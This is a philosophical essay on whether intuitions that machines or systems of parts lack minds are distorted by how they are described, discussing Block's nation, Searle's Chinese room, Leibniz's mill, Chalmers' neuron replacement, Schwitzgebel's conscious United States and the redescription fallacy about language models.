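Adleberg notes that we find it hard to see a person as conscious when we think of them as a machine, and easier to see Swampman as conscious when we picture him chatting with Davidson's friends. She argues that these judgements can't both track consciousness unless people stop being conscious when we think of them as machines. This shows that we can make conflicting judgements about the same system, at least one of which is wrong, but not that either judgement is worthless as evidence.

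A judgement is evidence if people are more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. In the invented figures used earlier to illustrate the response criterion, people who read inside descriptions deny a mind to 40 per cent of the systems that have one and 90 per cent of those that lack one. Many of these judgements are mistaken, but a denial is still 90/40, or 2.25, times as likely when a system lacks a mind as when it has one. Someone who initially thought the chances were even should, after a denial, put the chance of a mind at 40/(40 + 90), or about 31 per cent.

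The table gives the same calculation for both kinds of description and both answers.

| Description | Answer | Given to systems with minds | Given to systems without minds | Chance of a mind, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | "No mind" | 10% | 60% | 14% |
| Outside | "Mind" | 90% | 40% | 69% |
| Inside | "No mind" | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Inside | "Mind" | 60% | 10% | 86% |

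With these figures, the inside description makes a denial weaker evidence, since it lowers the ratio from 6 to 2.25. It also makes an ascription stronger evidence, so the opinion that the system has a mind counts for more from someone who has read all about its components than from someone who has only seen it from outside.

How confident someone should be after a denial of the inside kind also depends on how confident they were before it. Someone who was 90 per cent confident that a system had a mind should still be 80 per cent confident, while someone who began at 10 per cent should drop to about 5.

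A denial that a system has a mind is no evidence only if people are equally likely to make it whether or not the system has one. This would happen if a description of the parts led them to deny a mind to 90 per cent of both kinds of system. Adleberg's comparison with an unpowered infrared detector fits this extreme case, because such a detector gives the same reading everywhere. Her premises, however, support only a comparison with a detector that works badly. To reach her conclusion, she would need to show that describing the parts makes people equally likely to deny a mind to both kinds of system, not just that it influences their judgements.

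This gives little support to philosophers who cite the intuition against functionalism. Nobody knows how often systems of interacting parts have minds, least of all systems like a nation of people linked by radio. These philosophers are assuming that the intuition still separates minds from non-minds in a case unlike any that people have had a chance to learn from.

### How many answers depend on the wording

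Moral philosophers have already debated whether irrelevant changes in wording or order discredit intuitions. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong claimed that we can't rely on moral intuitions without independent support, because such *framing effects* influence them. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that whether they are reliable depends on how often the frame changes someone's answer.

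One of Demaree-Cotton's examples is an experiment by Haidt and Baron. Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda, and knows that a third of the cars from that year break down at around 50,000 miles. When Kathy asks which year had the defect, he tells her it was 1983. Participants rated how immoral the lie was if Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88 per cent rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66 per cent of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton takes the difference of 22 percentage points to mean that a randomly chosen participant had a 22 per cent chance of answering differently in the other order.

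She made the same calculation for the other studies she could find. On average, about 80 per cent of people would have given the same answer either way. She tentatively suggests that this is reliable enough to give an intuition some initial justification, and notes that Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unacceptable chance of error was 45 per cent.

However, a low rate of switching rules out only one source of error, because people can give the same wrong answer under both frames. Someone who firmly denied minds to everything, for example, would never switch. If 80 per cent of people would answer a yes-or-no question the same way under both frames, the other 20 per cent are right under one frame and wrong under the other. Averaged over the two frames, between 10 and 90 per cent of the answers could be correct, depending on how many of the consistent 80 per cent are right.

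The number of people who switch may also be higher than the calculation suggests. Some people might have condemned the lie to the friend more only when they read about the friend first, and they would partly cancel out those who moved the other way. The Mazda results are consistent with anywhere from 22 to 46 per cent of people switching. This uncertainty is one reason to run experiments in which the same people answer under both frames. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran one (*Moral framing effects within subjects*, 2021) and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

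Demaree-Cotton's average is also the wrong figure for readers of a thought experiment. Suppose again that 60 per cent of people ascribe pain to Block's nation after the outside description and 30 per cent after the inside one. If nobody switches in the opposite direction, 30 per cent of people would ascribe pain after the outside description but deny it after the inside one. These people are all among the 70 per cent who deny pain after the inside description, so the chance that one of these denials depends on the description is 30/70, or about 43 per cent. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that the chance varies in this way, but uses the average because people outside a laboratory rarely know which frame is affecting them. Readers of Searle or Block know which frame they were given, and most of those who cite the intuition are in the group to which the higher figure applies.

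Describing a system differently may make people less confident in their judgement even if it doesn't reverse it. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that framing can change the strength of a moral intuition without changing its content, and that this alone is a problem for moral philosophy. The same effect could matter a good deal for Block, who claims only a prima facie doubt. If a different description would change people's answer from "surely not" to "probably not", their intuition would be weaker evidence against functionalism.

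Edouard Machery is more pessimistic. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), he argues that the effects of presentation and of people's backgrounds are often large, and that we should suspend judgement about most philosophical cases. He blames the fact that such cases describe unusual situations and separate things that normally go together. Block's nation has both features, since everything else we know with a human functional organisation also has a human brain. So the average from studies of stories about lies and runaway trolleys may understate how much presentation affects judgements about the nation. But those studies changed only the framing, whereas describing a system's parts usually also adds information, and people who change their answer because of that information may be correcting a mistake.

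### Applying the same test to a brain

The parity argument is that we should check our intuitions about systems described as interacting parts against a case where we already know the answer. We know that people with working brains have experiences. If a brain described neuron by neuron also seems to have no mind, these intuitions are wrong in the one case we can check, and we should put little weight on the intuition that the nation of China has no mind.

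Block raises the objection to his own argument that if grey tissue seems no more likely to have experiences than a crowd of little men, there might be a prima facie doubt about systems with brains too. He replies that we know independently that we have brains and that we have experiences, which gives us overwhelming reason to ignore any doubt that the look of a brain might raise. We know nothing similar about homunculi-heads, his name for systems run by little men. He grants that his argument therefore depends partly on facts about what is inside us, but he doesn't regard that as a defect.

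The reply explains why we can be sure about brains and unsure about the nation, but it doesn't make the intuition any more trustworthy. If your smoke alarm goes off whenever you make toast, you can ignore it when you can see that nothing is on fire. When the same model goes off in the locked flat next door, you can't check, but the alarm is still only weak evidence of a fire. Similarly, suppose that, when people had no independent knowledge of the systems, parts descriptions made them deny a mind to 80 per cent of systems with minds and 90 per cent of systems without. A denial would then lower the probability that a system has a mind only from 50 to 47 per cent.

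A person with the little men in his head could give the same reply as Block. Block considers what he would say if X-rays showed thousands of trained fleas in his own head, each carrying out one entry of the machine table. He compares the question to asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. Supposing that a flea-headed person has experiences assumes what Block doubts. This is a fair answer to anyone who uses the fleas to prove that such people would have experiences. But suppose that flea-headed philosophers do exist and have experiences. They could argue that they know from their own case that fleas are enough, and that there is still a prima facie doubt about creatures with grey stuff in their heads. They would be wrong about us, but their argument would have the same form as Block's. This suggests that the doubt is weak evidence in either direction without the independent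 knowledge.

The parity argument also has a weak point, because people may not deny that a described brain has a mind. No experiment has shown that they do. Sytsma and Snater's participants, who read about a duplicate built molecule by molecule, rated its capacity for pain somewhat above the midpoint on average. When most of us read about neurons, we notice, as Leibniz did with his mill, that nothing in the account looks like an experience or explains one, but we don't conclude that the patient feels nothing. If readers of Block's scenario have only this same reaction, they have no more reason to deny experience to the nation than to the patient. The parity argument doesn't address any further reason they may have.

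Block offers two further reasons. The first is that homunculi-heads, unlike us, are designed to mimic something, so their design explains their screams and winces better than pain does. This is a good reason to discount the screams as evidence of pain, but it doesn't show that pain is absent, because a designer might produce the screams by producing pain. It also applies only to imitations. Block imagines a race of intelligent beings so slow that we could talk to them only with time-lapse photography. If we opened one up and found something like a crowd of little men, we couldn't explain its winces by saying that somebody had built it to copy ours.

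The other reason comes from a case in which a body full of little people does seem to have a mind. In a distant part of the universe, tiny people fly spaceships the size of our elementary particles to imitate oxygen, carbon and other elements. You settle there without knowing this, and after a few years of eating the food and breathing the air, most of your body is made of these spaceships. Block thinks you could still feel pain, because your synapses work as before. He concludes that our intuitions partly reflect the "not unreasonable" view that having a mind depends on having a psychology or neurophysiology like ours. The hollow head run by little men need not have either.

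That would be a respectable basis for the intuition about the nation. But the two stories also present things in a different order. The spaceship story starts with you as a person and introduces the little people later, whereas the hollow-head story introduces the men in the head almost from the start. If Adleberg is right that first descriptions matter most, we would expect the same pair of reactions. One could tell the explanations apart with a version that starts with the spaceships and only later reveals that they make up a colonist who is eating breakfast.

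Block's reply to the parity argument gives us very little basis for judging systems that resemble us on the surface but differ inside. In *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Pautz and Stoljar list one of his later examples, the android Commander Data from *Star Trek*, as a "merely superficial functional isomorph of us". Block argues in his 2002 article *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* that we don't know what could count as a rational ground for deciding whether Data is conscious. He no longer treats an odd interior as a reason for denial.

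Block's 1978 argument relies on the principle that we should not accept a doctrine with an absurd conclusion if we have no independent reason to believe the doctrine or the conclusion and no way to explain the absurdity away. He knew of no such explanation, but said that one would undermine his argument. A presentation effect would explain away only the part of the absurdity that it accounts for. In the invented results for Anna and the nation, the description accounted for 1.2 points of a 4-point difference, so most of the difference would still support Block's argument.

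### Whether an outside description is any fairer

Adleberg suggests that if Searle had described the room's conversations and left out the mechanism, readers might have found it easier to imagine that the room has mental states. That is probably true, but it would be equally true of Block's machine with its list of conversations, which has no thoughts.

ELIZA was a simple program, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block describes how it kept such conversations going. It ranked its key words, so "My father is afraid of everybody" brought a reply about fathers rather than about everybody. It stored sentences containing "my" and returned to them when it had no other reply. As a last resort, it could ask who the psychiatrist was. A whole-system description of one of these sessions might omit all these tricks and still contain nothing false.

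Describing a system only from the outside can also hide a mind. The slow creatures Block imagines would seem almost lifeless to an ordinary observer, and only the time-lapse film would show them in conversation. He also points out that human judges might reject an intelligent machine merely because its style of thinking seemed machine-like. So leaving out the parts doesn't reliably make judgements more accurate, or even always push them in the same direction.

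The argument from irrelevant factors, if it works at all, should therefore apply to ascriptions of consciousness as well as denials. Describing a system from the outside is as irrelevant to whether it is conscious as describing its parts. This is consistent with Adleberg's conclusion that we shouldn't expect our intuitions to agree with any particular theory of mind. But a functionalist can't use her argument to dismiss the reaction to the rule book and then appeal to how natural it is to see a talking robot as conscious.

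We still have reason to think that other people are conscious. Although we usually know them from outside, we also know that they have brains like our own, and each of us knows from our own case that such a brain comes with consciousness. Reading both descriptions of a person therefore doesn't change our judgement that the person is conscious, and reading both descriptions of ELIZA settles that it isn't. People who have read both descriptions of Block's nation often remain torn, and treating one of the descriptions as neutral would only hide the disagreement.

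### Whether philosophers judge better

Most of the experiments on these questions used students or members of the public. Timothy Williamson has argued that philosophers are experts at thought experiments, as scientists are at laboratory experiments. If he is right, trained readers may be able to ignore irrelevant details in a description, even when those details influence everyone else.

Adleberg replies that she knows of no evidence that philosophers' intuitions about consciousness differ from other people's, and that anyone who thinks philosophers' intuitions are more reliable should have to show it. She adds that philosophers are often committed to a theory of mind, which could bias them in its favour. The first part of this reply overlooks Sytsma and Machery's 2010 experiment, in which people with a background in philosophy were clearly less willing than others to say that the robot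 Jimmy saw red.

Tobia et al. point out, however, that the expertise defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better, in the sense that irrelevant factors are less likely to influence them. The result about Jimmy shows only that the intuitions differ. Philosophers may have been more accurate, or they may have read "saw red" in the technical sense they had learned.

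Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested the second condition on moral cases in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. Some participants read that Programme A would save 200 of them, while Programme B had a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes in terms of how many people would die, so that 600 would die under Programme A. A similar scenario concerned a nuclear meltdown.

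Among the philosophers, 79 per cent chose the risky programme when the first scenario they read was about deaths, and 32 per cent when it was about people saved. Among the others, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. The effect was at least as large for the philosophers (47 percentage points, compared with 40), although the gap between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection or expertise reduced the framing effect among philosophers. They made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and told them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. This made no detectable difference to the framing effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on framing effects or already had a stable opinion about them. The order of trolley problems affected the judgements of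 ethics specialists too. Of those who read first about diverting a runaway boxcar onto one person, 26 per cent rated this as morally equal to pushing or dropping someone in front of it, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about it second.

The philosophers may have been responding sensibly to the wording. David Mandel suggests that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the safe programme a better choice. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the same wording should then have had the same effect in the second scenario each person read as in the first. Instead, the second answers moved towards those people gave to the opposite wording when it came first.

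These results make it hard to claim that philosophical training protects people from presentation effects in general. They show less about Searle's room, because all the cases were moral, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman say that further research is needed to find out whether philosophers' judgements in the philosophy of mind are as easy to influence. The two versions of the disease scenario also give the same numbers, whereas an inside description includes information that the outside one leaves out. Philosophers might be better than other people at working out what follows from that information, even if they are no better at ignoring how it is presented.

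A study of how philosophers understand words found a mixture of this kind. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, professional philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at suppressing inferences that a word suggests but the context rules out. But they were no less prone to the *linguistic salience bias*, in which a word's dominant meaning intrudes. Fischer and Sytsma used this bias to explain the effect of "zombie", so a philosopher who knows the term's technical meaning could still be slightly influenced by its association with the film monster.

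The largest survey of professional opinion on the Chinese room is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers. About 67 per cent of the philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards the view that the room doesn't understand, and about 18 per cent the view that it does. The survey can't show whether a good argument or a persuasive picture produced this majority, because it expected respondents to know the scenario already and so didn't vary the description. Some of them will have been reporting an intuition, while others were stating a consequence of a theory they hold for different reasons.

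The size of the majority also doesn't show how strong the evidence is. If each denial favoured "no understanding" by 2.25 to 1 and the denials were independent, ten of them together would favour it by more than 3,000 to 1. But most philosophers first read about the Chinese room in Searle's description or a textbook summary, and if that description misled one of them, it probably misled many others in the same way.

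## Arguments that do not depend on the intuitive judgement

Some philosophers who deny that the Chinese room understands Chinese rely on an argument, and may have no particular reaction to the picture of a man copying shapes. A good argument stays good however much descriptions influence people's judgements. We can look for such an argument in each famous case by setting aside the reader's immediate denial and asking what else supports the conclusion.

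### The mill as an argument about explanation

Leibniz loses the least, because he never asks the visitor to deny that the mill perceives, only to look for something that explains a perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind*, he held that nothing mechanical could possibly explain perception, and hence that perception could not be a physical process. The "hence" needs a defence. Duncan (2012), in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, finds one in the *New Essays*, Leibniz's commentary on John Locke. In outline, it runs as follows:

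1. We cannot conceive how sizes, shapes and motions could combine to produce something that thinks.
2. Whatever belongs to a thing naturally arises from its nature in a way that some creature could understand.
3. So matter does not think naturally.
4. God could make matter think by a miracle, but we should not explain the natural world by miracles.
5. So whatever thinks is not material.

Leibniz's mill argument depends on the judgement that no arrangement of parts could explain thinking, even if nobody has to judge that the mill lacks a mind. The claim that we cannot see how parts could explain thinking is much weaker than the claim that no creature could see how. Locke thought it hasty to reject thinking matter just because we cannot conceive of it.

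A few lines before the mill appears in the *New Essays*, Leibniz uses the same reasoning against Newton's theory of gravity. He could find no mechanical explanation of how matter could attract other matter, so he concluded that matter has no such power by nature. Duncan points out that this conclusion was false. Leibniz was looking for an explanation in terms of bodies pushing one another, and gravity doesn't work that way. Duncan grants that other kinds of physical explanation may also fail to explain thought, but the mistake shows how hard it is to tell whether something is impossible to explain or just hasn't been explained yet.

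In a 1702 reply to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, Leibniz wrote that failing to conceive of something doesn't prove it impossible unless one can show where it conflicts with reason. Paul Lodge quotes this remark in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* and takes it as a reason to look for a fuller argument behind the mill example.

### The mill as an argument about unity

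*Stepping Back Inside Leibniz's Mill* (1998), by Lodge and Marc Bobro, proposes an argument that does not depend on the intuitive judgement. It starts from Leibniz's definition of perception as the representation of many things in a single simple substance, meaning one without parts. A machine is made of matter, which always has parts. However fully we explain what those parts do, we have described only something divisible, so we have not explained a perception.

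Duncan agrees that Leibniz argued this way in a letter to Bayle, also from 1702. In it, Leibniz compares traces in the brain to an image in a mirror. The image may represent a room very accurately, but the mirror doesn't perceive the room, and a trace in the brain could not represent it any better. On Leibniz's definition, the mirror and the brain both lack a subject without parts.

Duncan does not think that this is the argument of the *Monadology*. He reads sections 16 and 17 together as an argument *for* the definition, which would be circular if the mill passage relied on that definition. He finds the argument from inexplicability there instead. Lodge replies that Leibniz has already established by section 14 that simple substances have states of this kind, so in the mill passage readers need only recognise that their own perceptions, which hold many things together, are such states.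 Lodge concedes that he and Bobro overstated their case, since section 17 never mentions unity.

Margaret Wilson thought that Leibniz had the unity of *consciousness* in mind, as when someone sees green and smells cabbage in one experience. Lodge objects that many perceptions, in Leibniz's sense, are not conscious. *Leibniz on Internal Action and Why Mills Can't Think* (2019) instead traces the argument to the idea that perception is active while matter is passive. Lodge finds this idea in several other passages about the mill, including a draft letter to Queen Sophie Charlotte.

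The argument from unity, which holds that only a thing without parts can perceive, doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to the mill. Lodge says that the mill adds no premise and only clarifies what a mechanical explanation has to work with. But a materialist has no reason to accept that perception requires a thing without parts. Twelve jurors can reach one verdict, and a brain with billions of parts might have one state that represents a whole room. Kant later made the related point that experience can be unified without the experiencer being an undivided thing.

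Some of the premise's appeal may also come from an intuition. If Barnett is right that we ordinarily conceive of conscious beings as simple, people may find Leibniz's definition natural for the same reason they find it hard to see a mind in a mill. Even if we ignored their reaction to the mill, the same intuition would then still make the more general premise appealing.

Duncan suggests that Leibniz used the definition to explain to himself why machines can't think, and the mill to persuade people who rejected the definition. The mill might persuade a materialist, but it relies on what the visitor fails to see. Leibniz can avoid that reliance by arguing from the definition, but no materialist accepts the definition.

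### The man and the system

Searle's original argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, is short:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, any system that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough.

The claim that Searle would not understand Chinese is a judgement about a case, but describing a system as parts can hardly have caused it. We deny that he understands because he has never learned Chinese and couldn't tell us which symbol means "hamburger", and we would judge a colleague the same way.

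The Berkeley researchers' *systems reply* accepts that Searle does not understand Chinese but denies that he is the system. The philosopher Georges Rey compares him to a computer's central processor. The whole system may still understand, and Jack Copeland adds that nothing follows about the whole from the person inside not understanding. Someone could accept this logical point and still doubt that the room understands anything.

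Searle answers that if the man memorises everything, the system is just a part of him, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, it can't either. This answer again uses the judgement that the man doesn't understand, which seems safe enough, but it also assumes that a person understands whatever any part of him understands. Copeland questions this assumption with the example of catching a cricket ball. He thinks this requires parts of the brain to solve tensor equations, which most cricketers could not do if asked.

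If Cole and Block are right that this man resembles a case of multiple personality, there are two subjects in his body, one who speaks only English and one who speaks only Chinese. Cole supports this with a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in the two languages express different memories and opinions, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. If there are minds behind these answers, there must be two, since one mind could not have both sets of beliefs. Neither would be the mind of the man running the program, who has his own memories and speaks English.

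Searle had considered a version of this idea in 1980. He replied that the two subsystems in the man would not be even remotely alike. The English one knows that the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese one "knows only that 'squiggle squiggle' is followed by 'squoggle squoggle'". The man certainly knows no more than that about the Chinese symbols, but the dispute is about whether the Chinese subsystem does, and Searle gives no separate evidence that it doesn't.

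Searle also accuses his critics of begging the question because, he says, their only reason for believing in a second subject is that the answers are good. This is fair if they claim that the second subject exists, but to answer his argument they need only the possibility that it does. Tim Maudlin likewise says that Searle has done nothing to rule out two separate minds existing at once. So neither the man's ignorance of Chinese nor the systems reply settles whether the room understands. To conclude that it doesn't, a reader must add another premise or rely on the feeling that a man with some paper couldn't amount to a second mind.

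### Form and content

Another premise comes from Searle's more general argument, which the Churchlands copied for their dark room. Its three premises, which Searle calls axioms, are that programs are formal, that minds have contents, and that form is not sufficient for content.

A program is formal because its rules mention only the symbols themselves. A machine can follow the rule "Print a 0 on the tape and move one square to the left" whatever the 0 stands for. A thought about the last presidential election has content because it is about the election.

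Searle's argument depends on the claim that form is not sufficient for content, which he defends in two ways. He says that the Chinese room demonstrated it, in which case the claim is no more secure than the inference that the room doesn't understand Chinese because the man inside doesn't. He also says that the claim is true by definition "at one level", in which case the argument wouldn't need the Chinese room.

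The definition may be correct about symbols on their own, but a computer running a program is more than symbols. Dennett notes that a program lying on a shelf can't even add. Chalmers parodies the argument by reasoning that recipes are formal, form is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The recipe on the page isn't crumbly, but it determines what a cook does to real flour and butter.

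Searle would answer, as he answered the Churchlands, that any further powers belong to the machine's physics and not to its program. A functionalist can reply that they could belong instead to the causal pattern that a running program fixes, meaning which states of the machine cause which others. This pattern is more than abstract symbols, but machines made of different materials can share it.

Whether such a pattern could have content depends on what gives anything content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two families of theories. According to one, a state of a system is about kiwis because of its connections to other states, such as those for "bird" and "flightless". According to the other, it is about kiwis because of the right causal connection to actual kiwis. A computer could meet either condition, though it might need a camera to meet the second. Searle answers that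 a camera would only give the man in the room more digits to process, which again raises the question of whether the man's ignorance matters.

In the 1990s Searle added an argument that doesn't use the man in the Chinese room. He claimed that computation exists only relative to an observer, since one could interpret even the molecules in a wall as running the word processor WordStar. If he is right, computation can't explain minds, which exist whether or not anyone interprets them. Chalmers and Block reply that a computer, unlike the wall, would have gone into the different states its program specifies if it had received different input.

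These arguments don't rely on intuitions about the Chinese room, so a presentation effect would not affect them. They also don't clearly favour Searle. He promised a "simple and decisive refutation", but these arguments make the case that the room doesn't understand Chinese depend on a theory of meaning that many philosophers reject.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers argues for the opposite conclusion in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He claims that two systems with the same causal organisation at a fine enough level have the same kinds of experiences, whatever they are made of. Suppose this is false, and a silicon duplicate of you would have no experiences. Surgeons could turn you into the duplicate by replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. At some point during the replacement, your experiences would have to either vanish suddenly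 or start to fade.

If a person's experiences vanished suddenly as their neurons were replaced, replacing a single neuron would switch off a whole mind, which seems unlikely. If the experiences faded, someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, might see bright red shirts at a basketball game as pale pink. But his brain's organisation hasn't changed, so he still says that they are bright red and, Chalmers thinks, still believes it. Joe is attentive and reasonable, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Actual people who are badly wrong about their own experience, such as blind patients who insist that they can see, have brains that function abnormally, but Joe's functions normally. Chalmers concludes that the experiences would most likely stay as they were.

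His other argument adds a switch that lets either a region of your brain or its silicon copy control your behaviour. If the copy produced blue experiences where the neurons produced red ones, flipping the switch would change your experience of the shirts' colour. You would not notice, because your brain's organisation would stay the same.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this kind of replacement to Searle's room. A patient, Otto, has a disease that disables his neurons one after another. Surgeons give him artificial ones, which Searle unknowingly operates by radio from his room, following instructions to move valves and switches. The rest of Otto's nervous system keeps working as before. If Otto's mind disappears at some point, it is hard to say when, or whether he could notice.

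These arguments still require judgements about cases. We have to agree that one neuron can't make all the difference, and that nobody could be as wrong as Joe without some fault in how his brain works. But neither judgement is about whether a collection of chips *seems* conscious, so a tendency to deny minds to things described in parts would not produce these judgements and might even work against them.

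The order of the story could influence readers the other way. They meet a healthy person first, and may keep thinking of Joe as that person out of habit. An experimenter could test this by telling the story backwards, starting with the silicon duplicate and replacing chips with neurons. The reasoning is the same in both directions, because its conclusion is only that the two ends must match, and we know independently that the end with the neurons is conscious. If readers found the backwards version much less convincing, the order would explain part of why the original persuades them.

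In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined the process differently: you might feel yourself going blind and want to say so, but hear your own voice say that you see a red object. Chalmers replies that your alarm would be a new belief, and that the organisation of your brain hasn't changed in any way that could correspond to it. This reply is convincing only if beliefs depend on that organisation. Someone who thinks that the chips can't have experiences may also think that they can't have beliefs. In that case Joe isn't mistaken about his experiences, because he gradually stops being someone who can hold beliefs at all.

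Whether the gradual replacement argument covers a system depends on in how much detail the system matches a person. Andy Clark, following William Lycan, accepts that a system could lack experiences if it matched a person only in its large functional units. The argument would support attributing experiences to the telephone version of Block's nation, in which each citizen does the job of a neuron. Chalmers extends it to a Chinese room by replacing the neurons with tiny demons, then having the demons take over one another's jobs until a single demon does everything with the help of written records. But it doesn't support attributing experiences to Block's original nation, whose citizens follow a table of rules, or to a room whose program works nothing like a brain.

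### The United States

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) argues that materialists, who think that everything is physical, should accept that the United States probably has experiences of its own, besides those of its citizens.

Schwitzgebel begins with two invented species. The supersquids of Sirius have limbs that can detach and swim away, and the parts of their nervous system communicate by flashes of light. The antheads of Antares look like woolly mammoths and hold intelligent conversations, but they have millions of insects inside them instead of neurons. He thinks a materialist who denied them consciousness because of their scattered or unfamiliar insides would be showing a kind of chauvinism. The United States is also a physical thing with scattered parts. It defends itself, watches for approaching asteroids, and issues reports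 about its own condition.

The country's parts also exchange a great deal of information. A brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections between neurons. The country has about 300 million people, and a human eye has about 10<sup>8</sup> light-sensitive cells. If one in 300 of those cells is responding to something people have done or made, that also gives about 10<sup>14</sup> connections between people.

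This calculation doesn't show much, because it counts connections regardless of what they do. A billboard that a million drivers glance at stimulates a vast number of cells, but it doesn't combine information from them as a neuron combines signals from its neighbours. Schwitzgebel could answer that materialists have not agreed on which kind of organisation matters. Their disagreement makes it harder for them to rule out consciousness in the United States, but it doesn't make such consciousness probable.

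Another response is that a conscious thing can't have other conscious things as its parts. Hilary Putnam adopted a rule of this kind for pain in the 1960s, to avoid attributing pain to swarms of bees. The rule seems arbitrary, and it would imply that Block's colonist stops feeling pain once tiny pilots make up most of his body. In 2015 François Kammerer proposed a narrower rule, that a group is not conscious if it behaves as it does because its conscious members have the group in mind, as officials do when they act for their country. This rule doesn't rule out the colonist's consciousness, because his pilots know nothing about him. Schwitzgebel objected that whether a group has experiences should not depend in this way on what its members are thinking.

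The argument relies on judgements about the aliens, which it describes in an order that helps its case. We meet the antheads as talking mammoths and learn about the insects afterwards, whereas Block tells us about the little men almost at once. A functionalist can argue directly from functionalism without using the aliens, but that argument will convince only functionalists.

Many readers will reject the conclusion as absurd, as Schwitzgebel expects. He argues only that it follows from materialism, so a reader could equally treat it as a reason to doubt materialism. But that would repeat Block's reasoning and rest on the same kind of intuitive denial that the system is conscious. If we give that denial no weight, we can't tell from the conditional claim alone whether the nation is conscious or materialism is false.

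### The redescription fallacy

People often argue that language models don't understand anything because they only predict the next word. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this the *redescription fallacy*, the mistake of arguing that a system can't have a certain capacity simply because we can describe its operations in simpler, less impressive terms. They compare it to arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a set of hammers hitting strings. That description is correct, but properly arranged hammers and strings can produce harmony.

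The fallacy is a mistake in reasoning, while a presentation effect is a fact about how people respond to descriptions. Someone whose judgements are unaffected by how a system is described could still wrongly infer "it understands nothing" from "it only predicts words". The inference would be valid with the further premise that nothing that works by predicting words can understand. Searle tried to supply such a premise for programs in general, so he was doing more than redescribing the Chinese room, even if his axioms are flawed.

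An experiment with the board game Othello shows why the further premise needs evidence. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model of the same type on lists of moves, and it learned to predict legal next moves. They had not given it the rules or shown it a board, but they could work out from its internal activity which squares were occupied and by which colour. When they altered that activity to match a different position, its predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position. It was true that the model only predicted the next move, but nobody could have told from that description whether it kept track of the board.

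The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a case in which a model produced the fallacy itself. In 2024, ChatGPT was asked whether it understood English words, and it said that it did. When asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it said that it worked by statistical correlations between words and so did not truly understand meaning. Neither answer is good evidence, because ChatGPT's training text contained many people saying both things.

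Exposing the fallacy doesn't show that a language model has any of the capacities that people deny it. Block's conversation machine only looks up sentences in a list. We know from how the list works that the machine can't think, though it would be a fallacy to conclude this from the word "only". ELIZA's defenders could also have complained about redescription. To establish a capacity, someone has to find it, as Li and colleagues did by changing the model's record of the board and watching the moves change. It is fairly clear what to look for when the capacity is keeping track of a board, but philosophers disagree about what would count as finding understanding, and even more about what would count as finding pain.
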